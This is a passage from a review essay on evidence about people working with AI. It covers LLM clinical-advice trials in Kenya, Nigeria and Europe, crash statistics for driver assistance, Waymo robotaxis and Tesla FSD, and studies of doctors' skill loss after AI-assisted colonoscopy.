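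The trial also doesn't rule out that the program is useful. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, so it would probably have missed a reduction of a quarter. They estimated that there were five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the program, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Deaths and hospital stays are more important but were even rarer, affecting 17 patients in the group without the program and 14 in the group with it. Detecting a modest difference in these would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

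### Better notes and half-followed advice

The program had a much clearer effect on what officers wrote. The panel reviewed notes from 2,000 visits and rated those written with the program higher in every respect. The adjusted odds ratios were 1.74 for an appropriate diagnosis, 1.71 for an appropriate treatment plan and 1.68 for a comprehensive note, and none of these differences is likely to be due to chance.

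More specific measures of care did not show the same improvement. Officers made the right choice about antibiotics (sometimes to give none) for 42% of patients with a fever when they used the program and 46% when they did not. This difference could easily be due to chance. The program also made no clear difference to unnecessary malaria drugs or to treatment for high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 it cost to run the language model, but the $0.04 excludes the cost of building and maintaining the system.

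The effect on patients may have been small because officers often didn't follow the program's advice. They fully followed fewer than a fifth of the 1,000 red alerts that the panel reviewed, although the panel judged only 4.2% of the advice unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The panel considered 71.6% of the officers' decisions about the advice unjustified.

The panel found 716 decisions unjustified, but officers ignored the advice completely in only 232 cases. In at least 484 of the unjustified decisions, therefore, the officer followed the advice fully or in part. Presumably, most of these officers took up one suggestion, such as ordering a test, and left out another that the panel thought was needed.

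This looks like self-anchoring, which also deprived the knee radiologists of most of the benefit of their machine. But an officer may have had a good reason that wasn't recorded in the notes. For example, a patient might have refused a test or already tried the drug that the program suggested.

### The same program a few months earlier

Korom and colleagues had reported much more encouraging results for AI Consult in 2025. They compared officers with and without the program across 39,849 patient visits. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when officers had the program. That means one fewer visit in every 18 had a diagnostic error, and one fewer in every 14 had a treatment error.

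The later trial's results seem to conflict with those of Korom and colleagues mainly because the two studies measured different things. Korom and colleagues' main results concerned errors that physicians could identify from the notes, and the later trial also found an improvement on that kind of measure. Neither study found a statistically significant difference in patients' recovery. In Korom and colleagues' study, 3.8% of patients whose officer had the program said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others.

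Another difference is that officers in the trial received no extra encouragement to follow the program's advice. In the 2025 study, the program's effect grew after Penda began its coaching and comparisons between colleagues. The 2025 figures therefore reflect both the program and a management campaign, while the trial is closer to what would happen if a clinic only switched the program on.

An improvement was also difficult to show in Penda's clinics because they already audited and gave officers regular feedback on their work, and because officers in the two groups worked side by side and could pass on what they had learned. A clinic with weaker supervision might gain more from the program, or its officers might ignore it.

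Judging care from notes is less reliable when the tool being tested checks those notes. AI Consult prompts officers to fill in missing details, and a reviewer who sees a fuller note is likely to conclude that the officer was more thorough. The largest reduction that Korom and colleagues found, 32%, was in history-taking errors, where a reviewer can't distinguish a question the officer never asked from an answer the officer never wrote down. When they used a language model instead of physicians to review the notes, the reduction in treatment errors rose from 13% to 22%. The model may have detected improvements that the physicians missed, or it may be biased towards notes that another language model has influenced.

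### Physicians who saw the same patients

Finding out whether better notes mean better care requires examining the patients as well as the notes. For *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) arranged such examinations at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria.

1. A community health worker with a three-year diploma examined the patient and wrote a plan, including tests, a provisional diagnosis and treatment.
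2. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker wrote a revised version.
3. A physician examined the same patient independently, without seeing either plan, and provided the actual treatment.
4. Research staff arranged extra tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infection in patients with relevant symptoms.
5. The physician then assessed both of the health worker's plans in random order, without being told which was which.

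Each patient had one plan from before the advice and one from after, so differences between patients could not distort the comparison as they may have in Kenya. The study randomised only the order in which the physician saw the two plans. For the first few weeks, a fault in the record system showed physicians the original plan first, so Abaluck and colleagues excluded those visits from the physicians' ratings, which reduced the sample from 660 visits to 491.

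In response to the advice, health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, the diagnosis for 41% and the tests for 33%. After 95% of visits, they reported that the advice had helped them provide better care.

The physicians who had examined the patients saw very little improvement. They found some error in 64% of the original plans, and the advice reduced this share by less than one percentage point. It made no difference to missing or incorrect diagnoses. The share of plans that left out a necessary drug fell from 38% to about 36%, but the number of tests the physicians thought had no clinical use rose by about a quarter.

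The laboratory results, which don't depend on anyone's opinion of a plan, were also mixed. The table shows the share of patients for whom the health worker ordered an unnecessary test (the result was negative or the patient had no relevant symptoms) and the share for whom the worker didn't order a test that would have been positive.

| Condition | Unnecessary test, before advice | After advice | Missed case, before advice | After advice |
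|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 52% | 48% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Urinary tract infection | 7% | 11% | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Anaemia | 8% | 13% | 10.0% | 9.8% |

Nearly 11% of the patients tested had anaemia, and health workers missed most cases both before and after the advice. The language model's advice led them to order more anaemia tests, but almost all the extra tests were for patients who turned out not to need them. The physicians missed about as many cases, which suggests that anaemia is hard to recognise from symptoms.

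Three academic physicians then reviewed the plans for 59 patients without meeting them. They found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the advice reduced this by 16 percentage points. For the same patients, the physicians at the clinics found a reduction of only about four points, which could have been due to chance. Relying on reviewers reading notes, as the 2025 Kenyan study did, would have made the program appear to work well.

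The reviewers who only saw the notes may have been right. Most of the disagreement seems to have concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more treatment. The academic physicians had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better. The clinic physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that these patients would keep up a more demanding treatment. The 59 patients were not typical, because Abaluck and colleagues had chosen cases with serious errors or large changes after the advice.

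The study also tested whether the health workers could tell good advice from bad. The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Its suggestions about tests and drugs were about as likely to move the health worker's plan away from the physician's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of all the recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

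These findings are a reason for caution about the Kenyan panel's verdict on the red alerts, because the panel worked from written records and had not examined the patients. Reviewers who have only the notes may tend to think better of a language model's advice than physicians who have met the patient. If so, some of the advice that Kenyan officers ignored may have been less useful than it looked, and some of the officers' "unjustified" decisions may have been sensible. The comparison is limited because the two programs had different instructions and red alerts covered only the problems that AI Consult rated most serious.

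The Nigerian health workers also knew that their plans would not affect anyone's treatment. They might have considered the advice more carefully if they had been responsible for the result. Incomplete notes explained some of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians', but not most of it. Giving the model the symptoms that the physician had recorded improved its advice, but closed only a small part of the gap.

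### Faster diagnosis without greater accuracy

MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model that can be sold for medical use in the European Union. The researchers gave 82 physicians in Germany and Norway three written cases of rare inflammatory diseases, taken from published reports. Only about a quarter of the physicians specialised in rheumatology.

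| | With Prof. Valmed | Usual resources | Prof. Valmed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 33.3% | 35.0% | 33.3% |
| Correct diagnosis among up to three | 49.2% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds | |

The difference in time was clear, whereas neither difference in accuracy between the two groups of physicians was statistically significant.

The physicians with Prof. Valmed also gave an answer before using it, and their accuracy rose from 22% to 33% once they had used it. The physicians who looked things up in their usual way did just as well, so the program did not improve on an ordinary search. Without this comparison group, the researchers might have attributed the rise to the program itself.

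Physicians' confidence rose more than their accuracy. Their average confidence in their diagnoses was 39% before using the program and 57% afterwards, although only a third were correct. The researchers also found signs of over-reliance. The physicians' first diagnoses were right exactly as often as the program's, as would happen if most physicians adopted its answer, but an average alone can't prove that they did.

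An earlier trial had a similar result for a different reason. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning in written cases, compared with 74% for those without it. They gained almost nothing from GPT-4 even though it scored 92% alone, so they needed a better way of using it. A more accurate program might have helped the physicians who used Prof. Valmed, which was no more accurate than a doctor with ordinary references.

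Medical students did better in a randomised trial by some of the same researchers as the Prof. Valmed study. In *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025) found that students with a language model were significantly more accurate than both students with conventional resources and the model alone. This is synergy, but the students with the model took longer, averaging 505 seconds per case compared with 287 for the others.

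The students may have spent the extra time checking the model's suggestions against the details of the case, while the physicians may have saved time by accepting the suggestions they were given. The two trials can't confirm this, because their participants differed, as did what they already knew. But if the pair is more accurate because of this checking, a clinic that introduces such a program to shorten appointments may be giving up its main benefit to doctors.

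## Crash records from cars that share the driving

Cars today divide the driving between person and machine in three ways. In most, the person drives, and some of these cars brake or steer briefly to prevent a crash. In others, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches (SAE Level 2). A few, such as Waymo's robotaxis, drive with nobody at the wheel (Level 4). Researchers who compare these arrangements have to rely on crash records, without the random assignment that made the MASAI screening trial convincing.

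### The driver drives and the car steps in

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras, radar or other sensors to detect that a car is about to hit the one in front. It usually warns the driver first, then brakes if the driver doesn't respond. Mueller's *Advanced driver assistance* summarises the evidence for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). A 2017 IIHS study by Jessica Cicchino found that systems that warned and braked cut rear-end crashes by half, while systems that only warned, and so relied on the driver to react in time, cut them by 27%.

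A 2025 study by the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety also found that cars with these systems were much less likely to run into the car in front. That year, IIHS's sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), found larger reductions in insurance claims for systems with better ratings. Versions that recognise pedestrians reduced pedestrian crashes by 27%, although they can work poorly in the dark.

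Automatic braking also helps when it comes too late to prevent a crash. In an IIHS demonstration, a car that hit a stationary one at 25 mph (40 km/h) caused about $28,000 of damage. Automatic braking would have slowed the car to 12 mph, and a crash at that speed caused $5,700 of damage.

The driver keeps steering and watching the road, as Fitts's group would have wanted, so there is no handover in an emergency. Drivers also tend to leave the feature on. In 2023, researchers checked more than 2,000 cars arriving at dealerships and found it active in 93% of them. Some drivers may have become less careful because they expect the car to brake, but rear-end crashes halved even counting any extra ones this caused.

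### The car drives and the driver watches

Level 2 cars usually have emergency braking too, so they are best compared with cars that have only the crash-avoidance features. Continuous control could plausibly prevent more crashes, because it keeps a longer distance from the car in front and holds the car in the centre of the lane instead of correcting it at the edge.

HLDI looked for this benefit in insurance claims, and IIHS (2024) summarises the results. Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 with collision warning and emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property than Rogues without them. Adding Nissan's Level 2 system, ProPILOT Assist, brought no further reduction. BMW and Mini cars from 2013 to 2017 showed a 13% reduction with warning and braking. The reduction was 25% in cars that also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead.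 However, those cars also had a better version of emergency braking. BMW's Level 2 system brought no significant further reduction.

Insurance claims include many minor low-speed bumps, which could hide a benefit on motorways. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, therefore studied police-reported crashes of the same models in 17 US states between 2013 and 2022. She counted only crashes that a Level 2 system might prevent, those in which the car hit the one in front or drifted out of its lane. She estimated mileage from odometer readings and adjusted for the state, the driver's age and sex, and the car's model and year.

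Cicchino also repeated the analysis on roads with speed limits of 35 mph (56 km/h) or less, where drivers seldom use these systems. If the system itself prevents crashes, the difference should appear on motorways and largely disappear on slow roads. The table compares cars that had a Level 2 system with cars that had only the relevant crash-avoidance feature, and gives 95% confidence intervals. She left out rear-end crashes for BMW because of the difference in emergency braking.

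| Cars and crash type | Motorways and similar roads | Slow roads |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end | 26% fewer (45% fewer to no change) | 43% fewer (59% to 20% fewer) |
| Nissan, lane departure | 25% fewer (44% fewer to no change) | 31% fewer (49% to 7% fewer) |
| BMW, lane departure | 11% fewer (32% fewer to 17% more) | No significant difference |

Rogues with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist had a quarter fewer of these crashes on motorways, but the difference was at least as large on slow roads, so something about the cars or their owners other than the system probably explains much of it. Headlights are one possible explanation, because Rogues with the system were more likely to have the better ones, and the difference in lane-departure crashes on motorways was larger in the dark than in daylight. People who pay extra for the system may also drive differently.

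Cicchino found no convincing evidence of a benefit, but this does not show that there is none. She knew which cars had the system but not whether it was on. In one field test of a Volvo system, drivers used it for only 8% to 20% of their miles on motorway-type roads, depending on the version. If drivers use a system for 20% of those miles and it halves crashes while it is on, crashes on those roads fall by only about 10%. The BMW result is compatible with a benefit of that size or with some harm. The Nissans with Level 2 had only 69 lane-departure crashes on motorways. BMW and Nissan have since replaced these early systems.

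Other evidence is mixed. Cicchino cites a 2022 study of General Motors cars that found no meaningful difference in the same kinds of crash between cars with and without Super Cruise, the company's Level 2 system. A 2023 field study, however, found that Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with Super Cruise on than when driving themselves in similar conditions. Tesla makes the strongest claims of a benefit, but its figures need closer examination (see below).

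### Less than three seconds to take over

A Level 2 system could prevent some crashes and cause others. By following the car ahead steadily, it might avoid an emergency that a human driver would have got into. But a driver who has stopped paying attention might fail to deal with an emergency that the car can't handle. Crash totals show only the net effect.

There is good evidence that drivers pay less attention when they use Level 2 systems. According to the studies that Cicchino cites, they do other things more often than when they drive unaided, and look away from the road more often and for longer. Mueller adds that people who trust the system too much may not step in even when they see a hazard ahead.

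Takeover time is the time between when a driver needs to act and when they do. At Level 2 the car may give no warning, so this time includes noticing the problem. In a hypothetical case, the system of a car travelling at 110 km/h (30.6 metres per second) fails to detect a stationary lorry 150 metres ahead. Hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, stops the car in about 67 metres. That leaves the driver 83 metres, or 2.7 seconds, to notice the lorry, realise that the car isn't slowing down, and brake.

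A driver who brakes after 1.5 seconds stops about 37 metres short of the lorry, while one who was reading a message and brakes after four seconds hits it at 84 km/h.

Emergency braking might still save the second driver, and IIHS wants it to remain on whenever a Level 2 system is in use. But Cicchino points out that both systems rely on similar sensors with the same limitations. If the steering and speed control fails to detect the lorry, the emergency braking is more likely to miss it too. Because the two systems' errors are correlated, the inattentive driver is the only independent check.

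### The car drives alone

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were involved in 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% less frequent.

The gain varied a lot by type of crash. The table shows Waymo's estimate of how many injury crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.

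| Injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 |

Rear-end crashes fell least, probably because a robotaxi can do little to stop someone from driving into the back of it. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent IIHS study, supports this explanation. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Waymo's cars were also hit from behind 40% less often than human-driven cars, but that difference could be due to chance.

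Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries, over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own, although the researchers used a different method and an earlier period.

The human crash figures include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and many old cars without emergency braking. In Waymo's study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. Waymo agrees that a comparison with sober drivers would be valuable, but says that nobody has good figures for how far such drivers travel.

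Waymo's cars can also contact a remote employee for help understanding an unusual situation. This resembles deferral, so the crash rate reflects the performance of the cars and their remote staff together.

### What counts as a crash

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes that involve driving automation. For most of that time, driverless operators had to report any physical contact, however slight, while human drivers often don't tell the police even about crashes that cause real damage. Comparing crash counts from these two kinds of record is therefore badly misleading.

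Teoh and colleagues dealt with this by reading the companies' descriptions of 977 incidents. They left out those that were not really crashes, did not happen on a public road, or happened while a person was driving. For each of the others, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. For Waymo's driverless cars, the answer was "yes" or "maybe" in only 64 of 372 incidents.

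| What counts as a Waymo crash | Waymo crashes per million miles | Police-reported human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 372 incidents | 7.4 | 4.06 | 83% more |
| The 64 a person might have reported | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |

The same records can make Waymo look nearly twice as dangerous as human drivers or about three times as safe. The second comparison is much fairer, but it depends on judgement. The researchers had marked 39 of the 64 only as "maybe", so counting them was a cautious choice that worked against Waymo.

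Waymo, by contrast, adds crashes to the human total in its own figures, because a federal estimate suggests that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't make this adjustment in its figures for serious injuries and airbags, so it can't explain the overall result.

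The choice of area matters more. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo draws on the counties where it operates, gives more weight to the parts where its cars drive most, and adds unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues use police reports from the whole urban area. Each compares its human rate with a Waymo rate calculated by the same definition. Waymo finds a 90% reduction, and Teoh and colleagues find 76%. Comparing Waymo's own crash rate with Teoh and colleagues' human rate would give a much smaller reduction, but it would mean little because the two rates are defined differently.

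A simpler mistake is to compare the number of crashes among human drivers with the number of robotaxis involved in crashes. Waymo notes that in 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles in such crashes per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company that counts each of its cars involved in a crash has to compare its rate with the 3.3 figure.

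Empty cars also lower the injury count, since nobody inside them can get hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that a person might have reported, 31 involved a car with no one in it. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also down by 82%. This is a good answer, but it doesn't show exactly how much of the reduction in injuries comes from empty seats.

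Both analyses exclude motorways, so they can't show how Waymo's cars perform there. They also provide little evidence about deaths. In the data that Teoh and colleagues used, about one human-driven vehicle was involved in a fatal crash for every 45 million miles driven, so 50 million miles without a fatal crash could easily be luck. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to assess deaths separately.

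### Tesla's figures

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system that works on city streets as well as motorways. The news site Electrek reports Tesla's headline comparison of one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD and one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver, an eightfold difference. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) provides the intermediate figures in the table.

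| Who was driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Average US driver | 660,000 |
| Person in a Tesla without active safety features | 855,000 |
| Person in a Tesla with active safety features | 2.2 million |
| FSD with a person supervising | 5.3 million |

People driving a Tesla without FSD, but with features such as emergency braking, go more than three times as far between major collisions as the average driver, so FSD can't be the cause of that part of the difference. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety researcher Koopman calls Tesla's report "marketing puffery" and objects, among other things, that the average US car is more than 12 years old.

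The figures at the two ends of the table also use different definitions of a crash. Tesla bases the national average on crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing, but it counts its own major collisions mainly by whether airbags or other restraints deployed. A car can need towing without its airbags going off, which would make the average driver look worse. Tesla had no matching national figures for separate road types, so it divided the average between highways and other roads in the proportions it saw in its own manually driven cars. It acknowledges that such assumptions could raise or lower the average, and considers the comparison between its own cars the most direct.

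In that comparison, FSD still has 58% fewer major collisions per mile than a person driving a Tesla with active safety features. Road type could account for some of this difference. Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission to European regulators, reports that 63% of FSD miles in North America in 2025 were on highways, compared with 46% of miles that people drove themselves. Suppose that major collisions happen 0.2 times per million miles on highways and 0.8 times elsewhere, whoever is driving. The overall rate per million miles would then be 0.52 for people and 0.42 for FSD, so FSD would look 19% safer even though it prevented no crashes.

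Tesla answers this objection by comparing collision rates separately for each type of road. Major collisions were 40% to 69% less frequent with FSD on every type, with the smallest reduction on local streets. The mix of roads therefore can't explain the whole difference.

It is harder to rule out the effect of drivers choosing when to use the system. Tesla states that it could not adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. If drivers switch FSD off in heavy rain or at confusing roadworks, the most dangerous miles count as manual driving. The FSD figures also come only from cars with Hardware 4, a recent generation, while Tesla's definition of the manual group has no such limit, so some of the difference may still come from the FSD cars being newer.

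Tesla can reasonably argue that its figures should be taken seriously. It knows when the system was on, which Cicchino did not, and it has data from nearly two billion miles of FSD driving in 2025 alone. It also reports that only 2.5% of lane changes with FSD came within seven seconds after a warning from the driver monitor, which suggests that most drivers were at least looking at the road.

Tesla's figures conflict with Cicchino's IIHS study partly because the two compare different things. Cicchino compared cars with and without a system, so the miles driven with the system off could hide a real benefit. Tesla compares miles driven with and without the system, which can make the system look better than it is if drivers use it more on easy miles. Tesla could largely solve both problems by giving FSD to randomly chosen owners, encouraging them to use it, and comparing all their crashes, with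 the system on or off, with those of other owners. Until someone does this, the figures are compatible with a real benefit but can't show how large it is.

Even if the benefit is real, it comes from FSD and the driver together. These figures don't show how many collisions drivers prevented by taking over, so they are not evidence that FSD would be safe alone.

### Blacked-out reports

The federal reports could help outsiders check the companies' figures, but companies may redact parts of the reports as confidential. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two reports on fatal crashes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla had removed from both the account of the crash, the software version and the information about where the system was meant to operate. The Dutch regulator, which approved FSD in April 2026, also sealed its safety review at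 Tesla's request. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported further deaths in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* and raised the same concern about redacted records.

Without those details, a researcher can count a crash but can't tell whether the system made a mistake, the driver took over badly, or another vehicle caused it. A list of fatal crashes also doesn't show how dangerous a system is unless the researcher knows how far people drove with it and how many deaths to expect over that distance.

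The driverless companies redact their reports too. Teoh and colleagues found some blacked-out text in nearly all the incident descriptions they read, and a few were blacked out entirely. They could still calculate a crash rate for Waymo, because it publishes its mileage by city and year, but not for the other driverless companies. Waymo also links each crash it counts to the federal report, so other researchers can repeat its calculations. Teoh and colleagues want the government to bar companies from blacking out entire descriptions and to require them to report their mileage by month and place.

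## Studies of what people learn and forget with machine help

Most trials and crash records show how well people do with a machine's help. Tests of what people can do without it are routine in schools but rare among experienced professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study, on colonoscopy, with direct evidence that doctors had become worse at unaided work after using AI.

### Before and after AI at four Polish clinics

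In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four clinics that began using a polyp-outlining program in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The program then switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors worked with and without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the program arrived. They left out each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies after the program arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it.

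The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

| | Before AI | After AI arrived, days without it | After AI arrived, days with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Doctor found an adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval −10.5 to −1.6). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before (0.063 compared with 0.062), which is somewhat reassuring because these are the most likely to become cancer. But they found only about 90 across both periods, too few to rule out a modest decline.

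If the effect is real, some randomised trials may have overstated what AI adds. After the program arrived in the Polish clinics, AI seemed to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but both rates were below the 28.4% recorded before it arrived. A trial could therefore make the program look better than it is if the comparison doctors use AI on other days. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that nobody can tell how much this matters without checking whether the comparison doctors in each trial had been using AI.

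### Other reasons the rate might have fallen

The mix of patients changed between the two periods. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the clinics used the freed capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The median age fell from 62 to 59, which would lower detection because older people have more adenomas. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they classed age only as under 60 or not, and they did not know why more than a third of patients were having a colonoscopy.

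The results on days with AI also suggest that something besides skill had changed. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points on average. The doctors in their study found adenomas in slightly fewer patients with AI than they had without it a few months earlier, though the difference could be due to chance. Either the doctors' skill had declined enough to cancel out the benefit of AI, or the new patients had fewer adenomas to find.

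Doctors were also busier in the second period, when the clinics did 1,382 colonoscopies, 74% more than in the first. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that tiredness or lack of time could have lowered detection. The researchers could not check this because they had no record of withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the tube out.

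Zhou adds that the paper does not make clear whether all the patients who had a colonoscopy without AI in the second period were randomly assigned to it. If staff moved some patients to particular days, those examined without AI may have been unusual.

The fall also varied widely between doctors and between clinics. Among the five women doctors, detection dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while among the 14 men it dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. Rates fell furthest at the clinics where they had started highest. Some of this may be regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually good result in one short period to be followed by a more ordinary one.

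Osmani doubts that doctors with nearly three decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. An eye-tracking experiment cited by Budzyń and colleagues found that doctors' eyes moved around the picture less when AI was on. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's outlines might keep waiting when it is off. Patients examined without AI would be worse off either way, but a habit should be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

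### A more reassuring result from Japan

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed doctors at one Japanese hospital from January 2021 to December 2023. The hospital installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the two kinds of room. The researchers then matched patients with similar recorded characteristics, which left 2,356 in each group. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part.

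The researchers divided the doctors into high detectors, who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI was introduced, and low detectors. They tracked each group with a cumulative sum, a running total that rises when doctors find adenomas more often than expected and falls when they find them less often. In the rooms without AI, high detectors kept improving and low detectors showed no significant change.

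This three-year study is much longer than the Polish one, but doctors may improve over that time through ordinary practice, which could hide a loss caused by AI. It had no comparison group of doctors who never used the program, so it can't show how much the participants would have improved without it. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the findings reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

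In February 2026 the same journal published a disagreement about these data. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that doctors found significantly more large adenomas, high-grade adenomas and invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. They suggested that the program distracts doctors from dangerous growths by drawing attention to trivial ones. This would be a harm during AI use rather than a loss of skill, but it would make a steady adenoma detection rate much less reassuring.

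The *Reply to Henry and East* accepts the figures but attributes them to small numbers and to differences between the patients that the matching missed. The cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, and growths that size are hard to overlook with or without AI. The argument is sensible, but it weakens the original study, because if the matching left one group with far more cancer than the other, the groups may have differed in other ways too.

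The reply's numbers are also hard to reconcile with each other.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| High-grade adenomas, as reported | 72 (3.0%) | 79 (4.6%) |
| As a share of 2,356 patients | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Invasive cancers, as reported | 16 (0.7%) | 31 (1.8%) |
| As a share of 2,356 patients | 0.7% | 1.3% |

The percentages for the rooms without AI are too high if they are shares of patients. They might be shares of all the growths found, in which case AI would lower them simply by finding more small growths. The difference in high-grade adenomas nearly disappears when patients are counted instead, but the rooms without AI still have about twice as many cancers.

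### Norwegian doctors after the program was removed

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested doctors for a loss of skill after taking away the GI Genius program. Mori was also the senior author of the Polish study. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before using the program, while using it, and after its removal. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

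| Doctors | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval makes a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate (0.69) unlikely, but it is still consistent with a fall in detection from 28% to about 23%.

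Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm might be temporary and fade once doctors stop using AI altogether. This would fit both studies, because the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days but still used it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it completely. It would also favour a changed habit over a lost skill as the explanation. However, the Norwegian trial also had no comparison group, its patients changed somewhat between phases, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

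### A trial that could settle the question

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for a period with AI and a period without it, in random order. The most important comparison is between doctors who have been using AI and doctors who have not, when both groups work without it in the same months and on similar patients. A change in the waiting list or the workload would then affect both groups equally.

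Such a trial should test doctors on AI-free days during a period of regular use, to show whether the Polish effect is real, and again several weeks after the program is removed, to show whether the effect lasts. Recording how long doctors take to withdraw the colonoscope, and having other doctors check the videos for missed polyps, would help to distinguish doctors who see less from those who hurry.

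The trial would need about 820 colonoscopies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, and about 3,400 in each group to detect a fall half that size. Allowing for differences between doctors would raise both numbers.

Some doctors don't want to wait for the result. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals schedule regular practice with the AI off and track performance with and without it separately. They prefer the term "skill reallocation" to "deskilling", because doctors who search less for polyps may pay more attention to other things, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. That exchange would be good only if the AI works and stays on. The Polish study didn't measure how much of the lining doctors exposed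 or what else they paid attention to, so it can't show whether this exchange happened.

### Older evidence from airline pilots

Researchers have been testing Bainbridge's warning that operators lose skills they don't use for longer in aviation. In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, Budzyń and two co-authors cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that heavy automation has reduced pilots' manual skills. The aviation research concerns autopilots, not programs that learn from data.

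Haslbeck and Hoermann asked 126 airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots kept to the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. But long-haul pilots make far fewer landings of any kind, so the study is better evidence that skills fade without practice than that autopilots cause the decline.

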